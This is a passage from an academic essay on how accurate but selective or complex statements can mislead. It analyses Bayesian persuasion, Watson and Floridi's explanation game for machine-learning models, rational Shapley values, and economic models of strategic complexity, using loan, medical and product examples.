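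Alice's case shows how uncertainty about the question weakens the sceptical inference. Suppose she thinks the bank is equally likely to consider race or ignore it. Suppose also that every bank that considers race mentions only money, and that half of the banks that ignore race do the same because they assume she is asking how to get a loan next time. If her bank mentions only money, her credence that it considers race should be 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. If every bank had known what she wanted to find out, she could have been certain. If the possibility of discrimination had never occurred to her, she would have inferred nothing from the bank's omission.

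### Choosing what to find out

Even full disclosure leaves the explainer some power, because he may be able to choose what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing, for example, which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows the design, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result.

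The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict only the guilty 30 per cent after a perfect one. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, among 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge then gives each of these 60 a 50 per cent chance of being guilty. This leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. She acquits the other 40, whom she knows to be innocent.

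The judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants although she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty. In one sense, the prosecutor has still not misled her. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, points out that a listener in such a model should have well-calibrated beliefs. Half of the defendants to whom the judge gives a 50 per cent chance of guilt are guilty, and her average credence in guilt is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. She also reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone, so by her own standard the investigation neither helped nor harmed her.

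For each of the 30 innocent people the judge convicts, the evidence lowers her credence in innocence from 70 to 50 per cent and leads her to a worse decision. But it raises her credence in innocence to 100 per cent for the other 40 innocent defendants, so her average credence in the truth rises for innocent defendants as well as for guilty ones. The number of innocent people convicted depends heavily on her payoffs, which treat convicting an innocent person as no worse than acquitting a guilty one. If she required a 90 per cent chance of guilt, the prosecutor could secure convictions in at most 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third, of cases, and she would convict only about three innocent people per 100 defendants.

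The sceptical inference doesn't help the judge because the prosecutor has withheld nothing. Kamenica notes that the outcome would be the same if the judge could see how much the prosecutor chose to learn but not what he found, and the prosecutor then decided which verifiable facts to reveal. Unravelling can force an explainer to say what he knows, but not to find out more. A bank could likewise choose how thoroughly to examine its own lending model.

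To choose this design, the prosecutor must know how likely the judge thinks guilt is. *Data-Driven Persuasion (2025)* considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants. If the judge convicts whenever guilt is more likely than innocence, anywhere from about 20 to 70 per cent of defendants could be guilty.

Accurate reports can still mislead the judge if she doesn't know how the investigation was designed. Suppose the prosecutor secretly replaces the investigation with one that incriminates everyone. He reports the result accurately, but she still thinks each incriminated defendant has a 50 per cent chance of being guilty. She convicts all 100 defendants and is right about only 30, whereas she would have been right about 70 if she had acquitted everyone.

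Accurate statements can therefore systematically mislead only if at least one of the assumptions behind unravelling fails. One failure may not be enough, because a buyer who knows how many sellers lack evidence is still no worse off, on average, for listening to sellers.

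## The explanation game of Watson and Floridi

An explainer who only wants to help still has to choose among accurate statements, because some will be too complex for the explainee and others will be irrelevant to her decision. The explanation game of Watson and Floridi, published online in *Synthese* in 2020, is a procedure for making that choice. Alice wants to know why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. She may be the loan applicant, or a doctor deciding whether to trust an unexpected diagnosis. Her partner, Bob, can run the model on any input with little or no effort. He does everything he can to help her predict, within some margin of error, what the model would return for cases close to the one she asked about.

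This is a game only in the sense that two players take turns under fixed rules. Bob has no payoffs of his own and gains nothing by misleading Alice, so she has no reason to be sceptical of him.

Watson and Floridi want explanations to help people audit a model for discrimination, check that it works for the right reasons, or learn about the world from a pattern it has found. To illustrate the second use, they describe an image classifier that labelled all its training pictures correctly but mislabelled every horse in a later test. The training pictures of horses all had a small watermark, which the model had learned to recognise.

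### Why accuracy is not enough

The game starts from Woodward's conditions for a good explanation. The explainer's account of how the outcome arises must be at least approximately accurate. It must give the actual outcome for the actual input and correctly describe some change in the input that would have changed the outcome.

Suppose a neural network correctly labels a picture as a cat, and Alice asks why. The network has about a hundred layers with a million parameters each, and Bob writes out the complete formula. His answer meets all of Woodward's conditions because it is accurate, gives "cat" for this picture, and gives "dog" if a dog replaces the cat. But the formula is the network itself, so it is just as opaque. Watson and Floridi compare it to the map in a Borges story, which is as large as the territory. Alice can't answer a what-if question without running the whole calculation,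 and the result would be another label she can't explain.

They therefore add simplicity as a second criterion, which they define as intelligibility to Alice rather than, say, the number of parameters in a model. If she understands the implications of one explanation better than those of another, it does not help her that the second is simpler by some general standard. Intelligibility depends largely on the terms Bob uses. For example, an explanation of a handwritten digit in terms of curves and edges may suit her better than one in terms of pixels.

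The third criterion, relevance, addresses a problem with the bank's answer about money, which hides an equally accurate and simple answer that matters more to Alice. Watson and Floridi call this problem counterfactual eclipse, and they knew of no method for explaining machine-learning models that explicitly protected against it.

### What the players bring

Alice has to supply a good deal of information before the game can start.

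| What Alice supplies | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| the output to be explained | her refusal |
| a contrast case (the output she expected or wanted) | an approval |
| a level of abstraction (the terms in which she wants the answer) | wealth and race |
| the choices open to her | sue or do not sue |
| hypotheses about the cause | wealth or race |
| a prior probability for each hypothesis | 50 per cent each |
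| the utility of each choice under each hypothesis | suing pays 5 if the cause was race and −1 if it was wealth; not suing pays 0 |

Bob uses the contrast case to decide which what-if questions matter. Suppose a model reads a handwritten 1 as a 7. The digit's lack of closed loops may explain why the model did not return an 8 or a 9, but Alice wants to know why it did not return a 1.

Bob supplies one or more families of simple models, such as short lists of if–then rules or weighted sums of a few features. He also supplies a loss function, which measures error, and a kernel, which can give more weight to cases that resemble Alice's. If he leaves out the kernel, he explains the model's behaviour in general instead of near her case.

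### A round of the game

1. Bob chooses a map, written ψ, that translates the original model's inputs and outputs into the terms Alice asked for. He might merge pixels into larger patches, or reduce ten possible digits to "1" and "not 1".
2. He runs the original model, f, on many inputs, translates the results, and fits a simpler model, g, to them.
3. Alice asks what-if questions about g. Bob tells her what g predicts and how large its error is.
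4. After enough answers, she forms her own model of g, called h, which she can use without his help.
5. She updates her beliefs about her hypotheses in the light of g and h, and works out which choice now has the highest expected utility.

The players can then repeat the process with other simple models and other maps. In symbols, a what-if question is E[Y′ | do(X′ = x)] = ?, where X′ is a translated feature and Y′ is the translated output. The "do" means that Alice sets the feature instead of observing it. If older applicants tend to have more savings, learning that someone has large savings suggests that she is older, but giving her more money would not make her older.

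Bob's task is harder when Alice suspects that her postcode stands in for her race, because he needs outside data and a second fitted model to estimate how postcode and race are related. He has to study society as well as the program, which may lead him to make new errors.

### The three scores

Watson and Floridi measure the error of a model by its average loss over n cases:

R(g, Z) = (1/n) × Σᵢ L(g, zᵢ)

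Here L(g, zᵢ) is the penalty for g's prediction in case zᵢ. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R is the share of answers that are wrong. Lower is better for each of the three scores below.

| Criterion | What it measures | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy | how badly Bob's model g predicts the original model | R(g, Z_f) ≤ ε₁ |
| simplicity | how badly Alice's model h predicts Bob's model | R(h, Z_g) ≤ ε₂ |
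| relevance | the expected utility of her best choice after the explanation, with its sign reversed | −E[u(a*, C) ∣ E] ≤ ε₃ |

Z_f holds the cases with the original model's outputs, and Z_g holds the translated cases. C is the set of hypotheses, E is what Alice has learned from the round, and a* is her best choice given E. The thresholds ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the amounts of error, complexity and irrelevance she will accept. An explanation that meets all three conditions is satisfactory.

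Suppose Bob's rule disagrees with the lending model on 5 cases out of 100, and Alice's idea of his rule disagrees with the rule on 10. The accuracy score is 0.05 and the simplicity score is 0.10. Alice asked about the lending model, and neither score directly measures how often she would be wrong about it. But if both scores use the same 100 cases, she would be wrong about the model on 5 to 15 of them. So if both scores are low, she can answer what-if questions well.

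### The frontier and the guarantee

One explanation dominates another if it is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the others. The explanations that no other explanation dominates form the Pareto frontier, from which Alice can choose. For example, suppose two explanations are equally relevant, but one has an error of 0.05 and a simplicity score of 0.20, and the other has an error of 0.15 and a simplicity score of 0.02. Lower is better on both scores, so neither explanation dominates the other. An explanation on the frontier may still not satisfy Alice. If she accepts no more than 0.10 on either score, neither of these is satisfactory, and she must relax her thresholds or start a new round with different inputs.

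Watson and Floridi state that the players are almost certain to converge on such a frontier under three conditions:

- The families of models from which Bob and Alice choose have finite VC dimension.
- Each what-if question has a single answer that the players can determine from what they know.
- Alice is rational and consistently updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that a family of models can label in every possible way. Take the family of rules that approve everyone whose balance is above some threshold. Bob can approve or refuse any one applicant by moving the threshold. But with two applicants he can never approve the poorer and refuse the richer, so this family has a VC dimension of 1. The condition prevents the players from choosing among models so flexible that they could fit any data, and so ensures that the errors they measure approach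 the true errors as they test more cases.

The second condition is easy to meet when Alice asks only about the lending model's own inputs, because Bob can change an input and run the model again. It may fail when she asks about race and the model uses postcodes.

The guarantee also covers speed. A round takes polynomial time if each step does, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The hard step is finding a suitable map. A model with d features has 2ᵈ subsets of features, more than a billion when d is 30, so Bob cannot try them all. Watson and Floridi think that someone has to narrow the options to those likely to interest Alice, and that the best way to do so depends on the context.

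This seems to seriously limit how far the game can protect Alice from counterfactual eclipse. If Bob's map leaves out race, the players may converge on the best explanation that does not mention race. The rules offer some protection by requiring the map to help Alice test at least one of her hypotheses, but race won't be among them if she doesn't suspect it.

### The bank calculation

Watson and Floridi use the loan example to show how the scores work. Bob has two explanations of Alice's refusal. In one, the bank lends to anyone wealthy, and in the other, it lends to anyone white. Watson and Floridi assume that the four kinds of applicant are equally common.

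| Applicant | The bank's decision | "Lends if wealthy" | "Lends if white" |
|---|---|---|---|
| wealthy and white | lend | lend | lend |
| wealthy and Black | lend | lend | refuse |
| poor and white | lend | refuse | lend |
| poor and Black | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Each explanation is wrong about one kind of applicant in four, so each has an error of 0.25. Alice can predict perfectly what either rule would do, so both have a simplicity score of 0. They differ only in their effect on her beliefs. The wealth explanation raises her credence in the wealth hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, and the race explanation does the same for the race hypothesis. The expected utility of suing is then

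- after the wealth explanation, 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4
- after the race explanation, 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 5 = 4.4

Not suing is always worth 0, so Alice's best choice is worth 0 after the wealth explanation and 4.4 after the race explanation. The race explanation is more relevant and no worse on the other two criteria, so it dominates the wealth explanation.

With no explanation, Alice would have sued, since at even odds suing has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 5 = 2. The wealth explanation leads her not to sue, while the race explanation doesn't change her decision.

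The calculation relies on the figures of 0.9 and 0.1, which Watson and Floridi stipulate. By Bayes' rule, Alice can move from even odds to 0.9 only if she thinks she would be nine times as likely to hear the wealth explanation if wealth was the cause as if race was. A trusting Alice might believe this, but an Alice who takes the explanation literally and starts with the four possible lending rules would still be 50 per cent confident, after hearing about her finances, that race counts at this bank. With the payoffs in this example, Alice sues whenever her credence in the race hypothesis is above one in six, so she would still sue. She would also sue if her credence fell only slightly less than Watson and Floridi stipulate.

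Her two hypotheses also exclude each other, although race and wealth both decided her case at this bank. Bob could have given her a third explanation, that the bank refuses only people who are neither white nor wealthy. This explanation has zero error and is hardly more difficult to follow. She would also learn from it that race counts, so she would sue. On these numbers it dominates both other explanations, and Bob could have found it by looking for the most accurate simple rule, without considering relevance.

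A small change to the example avoids this problem. Suppose Bob could say either that the bank lends to Black applicants only if they are wealthy, or that it lends to poor applicants only if they are white. Both statements now have zero error, just like the full rule, so Bob needs some further criterion to prefer the one about race. They are also closer to what the bank told Alice, since it said "because of your finances" without claiming that race makes no difference.

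It is also unclear who should score the explanations. If Alice plays a round with each one, she hears both, so the evidence for wealth and the evidence for race cancel out and she is back at even odds. To score them separately, she would have to forget one while considering the other. Bob could do the calculation in advance, but he would need to know her utilities and predict her reaction. And since he is on her side, he could simply tell her both reasons. Watson and Floridi leave to future work a version in which Bob competes with a second explainer, Carol, and the two serve opposing interests. The current game also doesn't cover a bank that chooses its answer strategically.

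### Good news and useful news

A more basic problem with the relevance score is that an explanation can score well just by containing good news. For example, a patient might think she has a 5 per cent chance of being ill.

| | If she is ill | If she is well |
|---|---|---|
| treatment | −5 | −1 |
| no treatment | −20 | 0 |

Treatment has an expected utility of 0.05 × (−5) + 0.95 × (−1) = −1.2, and going without has one of 0.05 × (−20) = −1, so she plans to go without. In fact she is ill. If Bob tells her so, she chooses treatment and gets −5 instead of −20, an improvement of 15. But under the rules of the game, the relevance of his statement is the expected utility of her best choice after hearing it, which is −5.

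Now suppose Bob instead says that she will receive a bonus worth 3 whether or not she is ill and whatever she decides. This is also true and just as easy to understand. She still goes without treatment, with an expected utility of −1 + 3 = 2. In this game, the bonus therefore counts as more relevant than the illness, although hearing about it doesn't improve her decision. The bonus is not much of an explanation, but any explanation containing equally good news would raise the same problem.

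An obvious repair is to score the gain from changing the choice:

gain = E[u(new choice) | E] − E[u(old choice) | E]

Both terms use the beliefs she has after the statement, so good or bad news that affects the two choices equally now cancels out. "You are ill" gets −5 − (−20) = 15, and the news of the bonus gets 0.

The original score works for deciding what to find out, before anyone knows the answer. A perfect free test would give the patient an expected utility of 0.05 × (−5) + 0.95 × 0 = −0.25, compared with −1 if she decides at once. The difference of 0.75 is the value of information, which is also the average gain, 0.05 × 15. Good and bad news balance out in advance for someone whose beliefs are consistent, but not when Bob already knows the facts and is choosing which one to mention.

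The repair does not fix the bank example, because it still relies on what Alice believes after the explanation. A change of mind always looks like an improvement when judged by her new beliefs, so her gain can never be negative. The table compares three ways of scoring the two explanations. The last column assumes that suing really would pay 5, because race did count.

| Explanation | Score in the game | Gain by her new beliefs | Gain given the truth |
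|---|---|---|---|
| wealth | 0 | 0.4 | −5 |
| race | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

The wealth explanation is the more useful one when judged by Alice's new beliefs, because it seems to have saved her from a lawsuit with an expected utility of −0.4. Only the last column, which applies the decision test, shows that the explanation did harm. Bob can use that test if he knows how the bank decides and what she was planning to do.

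The race explanation gets 0 in the last column because Alice was going to sue anyway. If she had initially given the race hypothesis only 10 per cent credence, she would not have sued, and an explanation that persuaded her to do so would have gained her 5. An explanation's relevance therefore depends on the explainee's prior beliefs as well as her utilities. Watson and Floridi ask Alice for both, but they don't compare her new choice with her old one when they score an explanation.

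### Objections and replies

Watson and Floridi expect some readers to object that the game requires too much of Alice. If she could supply all those probabilities and utilities, and reason from them perfectly, she might not need much help. They reply that idealisations are useful in other fields, as frictionless planes have been in physics. They also think an applicant may well ask for an explanation because she already suspects discrimination, and that the players can make vague starting points more precise from one round to the next. They add that Alice's utilities can come from a simple ranking of the possible results.

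A ranking of outcomes does not seem to be enough to decide whether to sue. Suppose suing is worth 5 to one applicant if race counted and −1 if it did not, while for another the values are 1 and −2. Both prefer a justified lawsuit to no lawsuit, and no lawsuit to an unjustified one. Yet at even odds, suing has an expected utility of 2 for the first applicant, who should sue, and −0.5 for the second, who should not.

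They also reply that Alice and Bob need not be individuals. Each could be a group of people and machines working together, and the game matters if it is possible and fruitful, whether or not one particular Alice can play it. This makes the demands on Alice more reasonable, but it weakens the argument for simplicity. If Alice includes a computer, she could predict the outputs of the hundred-layer formula perfectly. The formula would then get the best possible simplicity score, even though the people involved would understand it no better.

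A second objection is that if simplicity and relevance depend on Alice, then any explanation is as good as any other. Watson and Floridi answer that the scores are objective once the players have fixed their inputs. Even if there were one true explanation of every event, perhaps in terms of fundamental physics, it would usually be of little use to Alice. Their answer seems right, because what is relevant to Alice can depend on her circumstances without being a matter of opinion, just as the right dose of a medicine can depend on the patient's weight. But objective scores alone do not determine which explanation is best overall, since the players still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

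The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for important decisions people should use models that are easy to interpret instead of explaining opaque ones, because an interpretable model will often predict about as well. Watson and Floridi reply that nothing guarantees this, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states roughly that no single method is best for every problem. The theorem doesn't show whether a simple model would do well at lending in particular. They also point out that a company can keep even a simple model secret, which seems the stronger reply. Their own example supports it, because the bank's rule has only two conditions and the bank could still mislead Alice about it.

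Zerilli and colleagues object to holding algorithms to a higher standard of explanation than people. People are bad at explaining their own decisions, and society accredits judges and doctors partly on their track record. Watson and Floridi agree that people explain themselves unreliably, but see this as a reason to explain algorithms, since investigators can test an algorithm in ways that they cannot test a person. This advantage is limited to those with access to the model, which Alice lacks.

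### Watson's later version

Watson restates the game in his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (2021), without changing the relevance score. In *Rational Shapley Values* (2021), he builds the same score into Shapley values, an existing method for explaining predictions. Shapley values divide the difference between one prediction and a baseline among the features that produced it. To calculate them, an analyst reveals a person's features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages these changes over every possible order.

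If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, Alice's chance of a loan is 75 per cent before the analyst reveals anything about her. Learning that she is poor lowers it to 50 per cent, and then learning that she is Black lowers it to zero. If the analyst reveals her race first, race accounts for 25 points of the drop and poverty for the remaining 50. Each feature gets an average of −37.5 points, so in this case the ordinary method would have shown Alice that her race contributed as much to the refusal as her poverty.

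The result depends on the comparison group. If the analyst compares Alice only with poor white applicants, race accounts for the whole refusal and poverty for none of it. If he compares her with wealthy Black applicants, poverty accounts for all of it. Watson and Floridi had complained that popular tools always compare a person with the average, so they cannot explain why someone got an average credit score instead of a good one. Watson lets the person receiving the explanation propose several comparison groups, then selects the one whose Shapley values give her best choice the highest expected utility. He calls this requirement the rationality axiom and proves that his method is the only one of its general type that satisfies it along with the four standard axioms for Shapley values.

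The good-news problem remains. In one application, Watson studies COMPAS, a statistical model that assigns risk scores to defendants awaiting trial. Its makers have not released it, so he trains a substitute on data on about 12,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. He compares high-risk defendants first with everyone in the data, and then with 356 defendants who were no older than 33, had at least one prior offence and had a predicted risk in the lower half. The gap between Black and white defendants in the values assigned to race was significantly larger in the second comparison.

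He then imagines a 21-year-old Black defendant with one prior offence, deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS. The payoffs and the even prior odds are the same as Alice's. Both comparisons favour suing, but Watson prefers the second because it raises the defendant's credence in bias and therefore the expected reward. But the defendant would have sued without either comparison, so neither changed the decision. The procedure also seems to encourage a biased choice of evidence. With these payoffs, the expected reward rises with the credence in bias, so a defendant who maximises it will pick whichever comparison group makes bias look most likely.

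A second example better supports taking the explainee's preferences into account, but the utilities assigned in it undermine the point. Bert and Ernie have identical medical records and the same high risk score for diabetes. Bert cannot imagine giving up bread and pasta, and Ernie loves meat. Watson's method gives Bert an explanation that stresses body mass index, which a low-fat diet might reduce, and gives Ernie one that puts more weight on blood pressure, which a low-carbohydrate diet might help with. But in the table of utilities, Bert gets 5 from the low-fat diet if his score falls and −1 if it does not, compared with 1 and −6 from the other diet. In Watson's formula for expected utility, the chance that the score falls does not depend on which diet Bert chooses. He should therefore choose the low-fat diet whatever he believes, and no explanation could improve his choice. The example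 would work if each man could learn from his explanation how likely each diet was to lower his score.

Watson's procedure leaves open which comparison groups to consider, just as the original game left the choice of map to the players. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) notes that his framework, by design, gives no concrete guidance on choosing the group or turning the resulting values into practical actions. If nobody proposes comparing Alice with poor white applicants, she may receive accurate values that attribute nothing to her race.

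## Accurate statements that are too complex

The explanation game rules out answers that Alice cannot use to make her own predictions, but a real bank could still send her one. An answer she cannot follow at all may not change her beliefs, but one she partly understands, or wrongly thinks she understands, can do more harm.

### What makes a statement complex

Some measures of complexity depend only on the text, and they can be poor guides to how hard it is for a reader to use. Length is the most obvious measure, but a contract that states each fee where it applies is longer than one full of cross-references, and easier to follow. The number of parameters is not much better. A customer can use a table of 200 bank charges by finding her own row, but she may be unable to use a compound interest formula with three parameters. Kolmogorov complexity can be just as poor a guide. It is low for the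 first million digits of π, because a short program can print them, but few people could work out the hundredth digit by hand.

Other measures depend on the reader. One is the time and effort she needs to understand the statement. Another is how often she gets it wrong, which Watson and Floridi's simplicity score measures. These two can also differ. Adding up a long bill takes time, but she will probably get it right, while a double negative takes seconds to read and is easy to get backwards.

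Harding and colleagues discuss a short circuit that causes a fire and is also the most noteworthy event of the year. "The short circuit caused the fire" seems a better explanation than "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire", although both phrases refer to the same event and the two sentences are true in the same situations. Woodward attributes the difference to invariance, roughly how well a causal relationship holds up when circumstances change. Harding and colleagues reply that invariance concerns the events themselves, not the phrases people use for them. They think the longer phrase is worse because the listener must work out which event it refers to and might pick the wrong one.

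The ranking reverses for a listener who knows about the electrical fault, and knows that everyone considers it the most noteworthy event of the year, but has never learned the term "short circuit". He finds the seven-word phrase easier than the three-word one. No measure based only on the text can rank the two phrases correctly for both listeners.

In Harding and colleagues' formal model, the speaker subtracts a penalty for complexity from a message's usefulness when deciding what to say, and the listener always interprets the message correctly. They mention an alternative in which the listener is more likely to misinterpret a complex message. The choice matters because misinterpretation leads directly to false beliefs, while a penalty mainly leads people to say or read less.

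### Missing the clause that matters

Suppose a bank describes a loan in 40 accurate clauses, one of which allows it to double the interest rate after a year. Alice has time to read only eight, which she picks at random. Her chance of reading that clause is 8/40, or one in five. If the bank had sent her only ten clauses, including that one, her chance would have been four in five. If she needs to read two particular clauses of the 40 to work out what the bank can do, her chance of reading both is 8/40 × 7/39, or less than 4 per cent.

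Missing the clause does not have to mislead her. Suppose she initially thinks that half of all such loans allow the bank to double the rate. Having read eight clauses at random without finding the power, her credence that this loan includes it should be

0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

The borrower has learned very little, and if she realises this, she can ask for help or walk away. But she is misled if she treats the eight clauses as a fair summary of the loan and concludes that the rate is safe.

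The bank can make matters worse by choosing the order of the clauses. If it expects her to read only the first eight, it can put the decisive clause near the end, where she won't see it. Her credence should then stay at one half, because the first eight clauses would contain nothing alarming in either kind of loan.

### Misreading with confidence

Alice may also read the decisive clause and misunderstand it. Suppose a bank account is worth 1 to her if it has no exit fee and −4 if it has one, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Opening the account has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5, so without more information she would decline and get 0.

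The bank then shows her an accurate but convoluted clause about the fee. Whether or not the account has a fee, there is a 30 per cent chance that she reads the clause backwards. If she takes it to mean that there is no fee, she should be only 70 per cent confident. Opening the account would then have an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5, so she should still decline. But if it does not occur to her that she may have misread the clause, she will open the account whenever she takes it to mean that there is no fee. She reads it that way half the time, so reading the clause lowers her expected utility by 0.25.

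Good's theorem does not apply to her, because it assumes that she knows what she has learned. She thinks she has learned whether there is a fee, but she has learned only how the clause looked to her. The credence test would miss the problem. She is certain of the truth seven times in ten and of a falsehood the other three, so her average credence in the truth rises from 50 to 70 per cent. The decision test detects the problem because she loses as much from one bad account as she gains from four good ones.

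With these payoffs, an overconfident reader benefits from the clause if she misreads it less than 20 per cent of the time. A reader who knows her own error rate never expects to lose by reading it. An explainer could therefore help the overconfident reader by making the clause clearer or by making her aware of how easy it is to misread.

### Making bad news hard to read

An explainer may also make a statement complex deliberately. Suppose a product is worth either 10 or 0 to a buyer, with equal probability. The seller knows which and must report it accurately, but he decides how complex the report is. Buyers always understand a simple report but understand a complex one with probability 0.4, and they know when they haven't understood. As before, the seller charges whatever the buyer thinks the product is worth.

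A naive buyer who fails to understand the report assumes the product has the average value, 5. The seller of a worthless product gets 0 with a simple report and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3 with a complex one, so he chooses the complex one. The seller of a good product gets 10 with a simple report and only 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 with a complex one, so he chooses the simple one. Although every report is accurate, buyers pay 6.5 on average for products worth 5 on average.

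A sceptical buyer realises that only the seller of a worthless product would choose a complex report. If she does not understand the report, she therefore values the product at 0, and the seller no longer gains 3. This inference takes one step, whereas unravelling with four qualities took several.

The gain disappears only if every buyer is sceptical. If one in ten is naive and the seller cannot tell which, a complex report earns him 0.3 on average, so it is worth writing if it costs less than that.

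### Explanations that take effort from both sides

The probability of 0.4 was fixed in that example, but in practice it depends on how hard each side tries. *Modes of Communication* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2005) models an explainer who puts effort into being clear and an explainee who puts effort into understanding. Dewatripont and Tirole observe that information often falls somewhere between proof and mere talk. A reader with enough time and training can check a thirty-page proof, but a reader with one minute to spare, or little mathematics, gets almost nothing from it and has to judge the theorem by its author's ability and motives.

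In the model, the explainer wants the explainee to agree to something, such as a loan. Suppose the loan is worth 1 to her if it suits her and −1 if it does not, while declining is worth 0. Both choose an effort between 0 and 1, and the probability that she understands is the product of the two. If the explainer's effort is 0.8 and hers is 0.5, she understands with probability 0.4. If he halves his effort, the probability drops to 0.2. Her effort also achieves less, so she has a reason to reduce it. If either makes no effort, the other's effort is wasted, so there is always an equilibrium in which neither makes any.

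They show that an explainee can be worse off when her interests are closer to the explainer's. Suppose neither knows whether the loan suits her. If the chance that it does is 49 per cent, she will take it only if she understands the explanation and finds that the loan suits her. If she has a 0.4 probability of understanding, and the effort reduces her payoff by 0.03, her expected payoff is 0.49 × 0.4 − 0.03, or about 0.17. If the chance is 51 per cent, she would take the loan without an explanation. Explaining it could only dissuade her, so the explainer stops trying, and her expected payoff falls to 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02.

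This applies when the listener only has to approve something. When she must understand an explanation to use it, as a chess player must understand his mentor's lesson, Dewatripont and Tirole find that more closely aligned interests help both sides.

The results change if the explainer knows whether the loan suits her. He then works at explaining it only when it does, so failing to understand him is bad news. Suppose the chance that it suits her is 60 per cent, and that she understands with probability 0.4 when he tries. If she fails to understand, her credence that the loan suits her drops to

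0.6 × 0.6 ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.47

and she declines. This behaviour is an equilibrium if her effort costs her less than 0.04, but there is another in which he explains nothing and she agrees anyway. Even a perfectly rational explainee need not treat an obscure answer as a warning, since this depends on whether people in her position usually receive clear ones.

She may also consider cues about the explainer, such as his expertise or track record. Dewatripont and Tirole find that a favourable cue encourages her to study the explanation, unless it is so favourable that she agrees without reading. An unfavourable one discourages her from studying it.

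In the basic model, the explainer never explains too much, because extra effort always makes him easier to understand. A draft of the paper also describes the opposite case, in which managers send a board of directors a huge amount of mostly minor information so that it won't find the important items too quickly. These managers put effort into being less clear, as the bank does when it buries one decisive clause among forty.

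### Complexity that makes readers less selective

In the earlier example, a sceptical buyer could see through complex reports because the seller of a worthless product could not copy a simple report without revealing the product's quality. Perez-Richet and Prady (2012), in *Complicating to Persuade?*, study a case in which copying is easy. A seller who knows whether his product is good or bad submits a report to someone who can accept or reject it, such as a rating agency. A good product has a natural level of complexity at which to describe it, and making the report simpler or more complex can take effort. The reader sees how complex the report is and decides how well to understand it. In a more complex report, each further bit of understanding takes more effort, so she settles for less.

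A bad seller who chose a different level of complexity from a good one would reveal that he is bad. Both therefore choose the same level, and the reader learns nothing about quality from the complexity itself. Many levels are possible in equilibrium. Perez-Richet and Prady focus on the one that good sellers prefer, since bad sellers have to copy them.

A simple report helps the reader recognise a good product, but whether a good seller wants one depends on what the reader would do without reading it. Suppose that studying the report gives her a score, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If she understands the report fairly well, the curve is centred on 0.8 for good products and −0.8 for bad ones. If the report is more complex and she understands it less well, the centres are 0.4 and −0.4. She accepts the product when her score and her prior belief together make it more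 likely to be good than bad. The table shows how often she accepts.

| Share of products that are good | Product | Accepted with the simpler report | Accepted with the more complex report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | good | 95% | 98% |
| 80% | bad | 53% | 91% |
| 20% | good | 47% | 9% |
| 20% | bad | 5% | 2% |

When most products are good, a reader who understands less of a report relies more on her prior belief that the product is good, so she rejects only products with very low scores. This helps good sellers a little and bad sellers a lot. When most products are bad, relying on her prior makes her stricter, so a complex report greatly reduces a good seller's chance of a sale.

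Perez-Richet and Prady find that sellers never complicate their reports beyond the natural level if the reader leans towards rejection, but may do so if she leans towards acceptance. In the second case, they prove that sellers will complicate their reports when simplifying is costly and even the reader's best achievable understanding is limited. With the numbers in the top half of the table, this limit means the centres of the two curves are at most about 0.83 from zero.

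The more complex report leaves the reader worse off than a simpler one would. If 80 of 100 products are good, she makes about 14 mistakes with the simpler report and between 19 and 20 with the more complex one. She would have made 20 by accepting every product without reading anything, so the complex report leaves her badly informed but does not mislead her. If she cannot tell how complex a report is and leans towards acceptance, bad sellers always complicate their reports, while good sellers may simplify theirs.

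In *The Good, the Bad and the Complex*, Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2020) let the seller design both the quality and the complexity of the product. They also find that complex products are not necessarily bad. Malenko (2020) discusses their work using a simpler model in which the seller does not know the quality either. The buyer's inspection is wrong with some probability, which complexity can raise from 0 to 50 per cent. Suppose she buys only if she is at least 75 per cent sure that the product is good.

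| Chance that the product is good | Error rate the seller chooses | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 25% | 10% | 30% |

In the top row she would buy without inspecting, so the seller makes the inspection useless. In the middle row he has to convince her, and errors would lose him more sales of good products than they would gain him of bad ones. In the bottom row errors gain him sales, so he adds them until she is barely willing to buy. Complexity is therefore highest for the most promising product and lowest for the middling one. If she insisted on being 90 per cent sure, the seller in the top row would have to be fully transparent. In this market she could not rely on the rule of thumb that complexity means bad news, although it worked in the example with qualities of 10 and 0.

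### Complex prices

Complexity can also harm buyers who know exactly how good a product is, because it stops them from comparing prices. *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009) tries to explain why identical financial products sell at different prices, and why prices can stay above cost even when many firms compete. In the model, firms make their prices complex, which prevents some consumers from learning market prices and gives the firms more power to set them.

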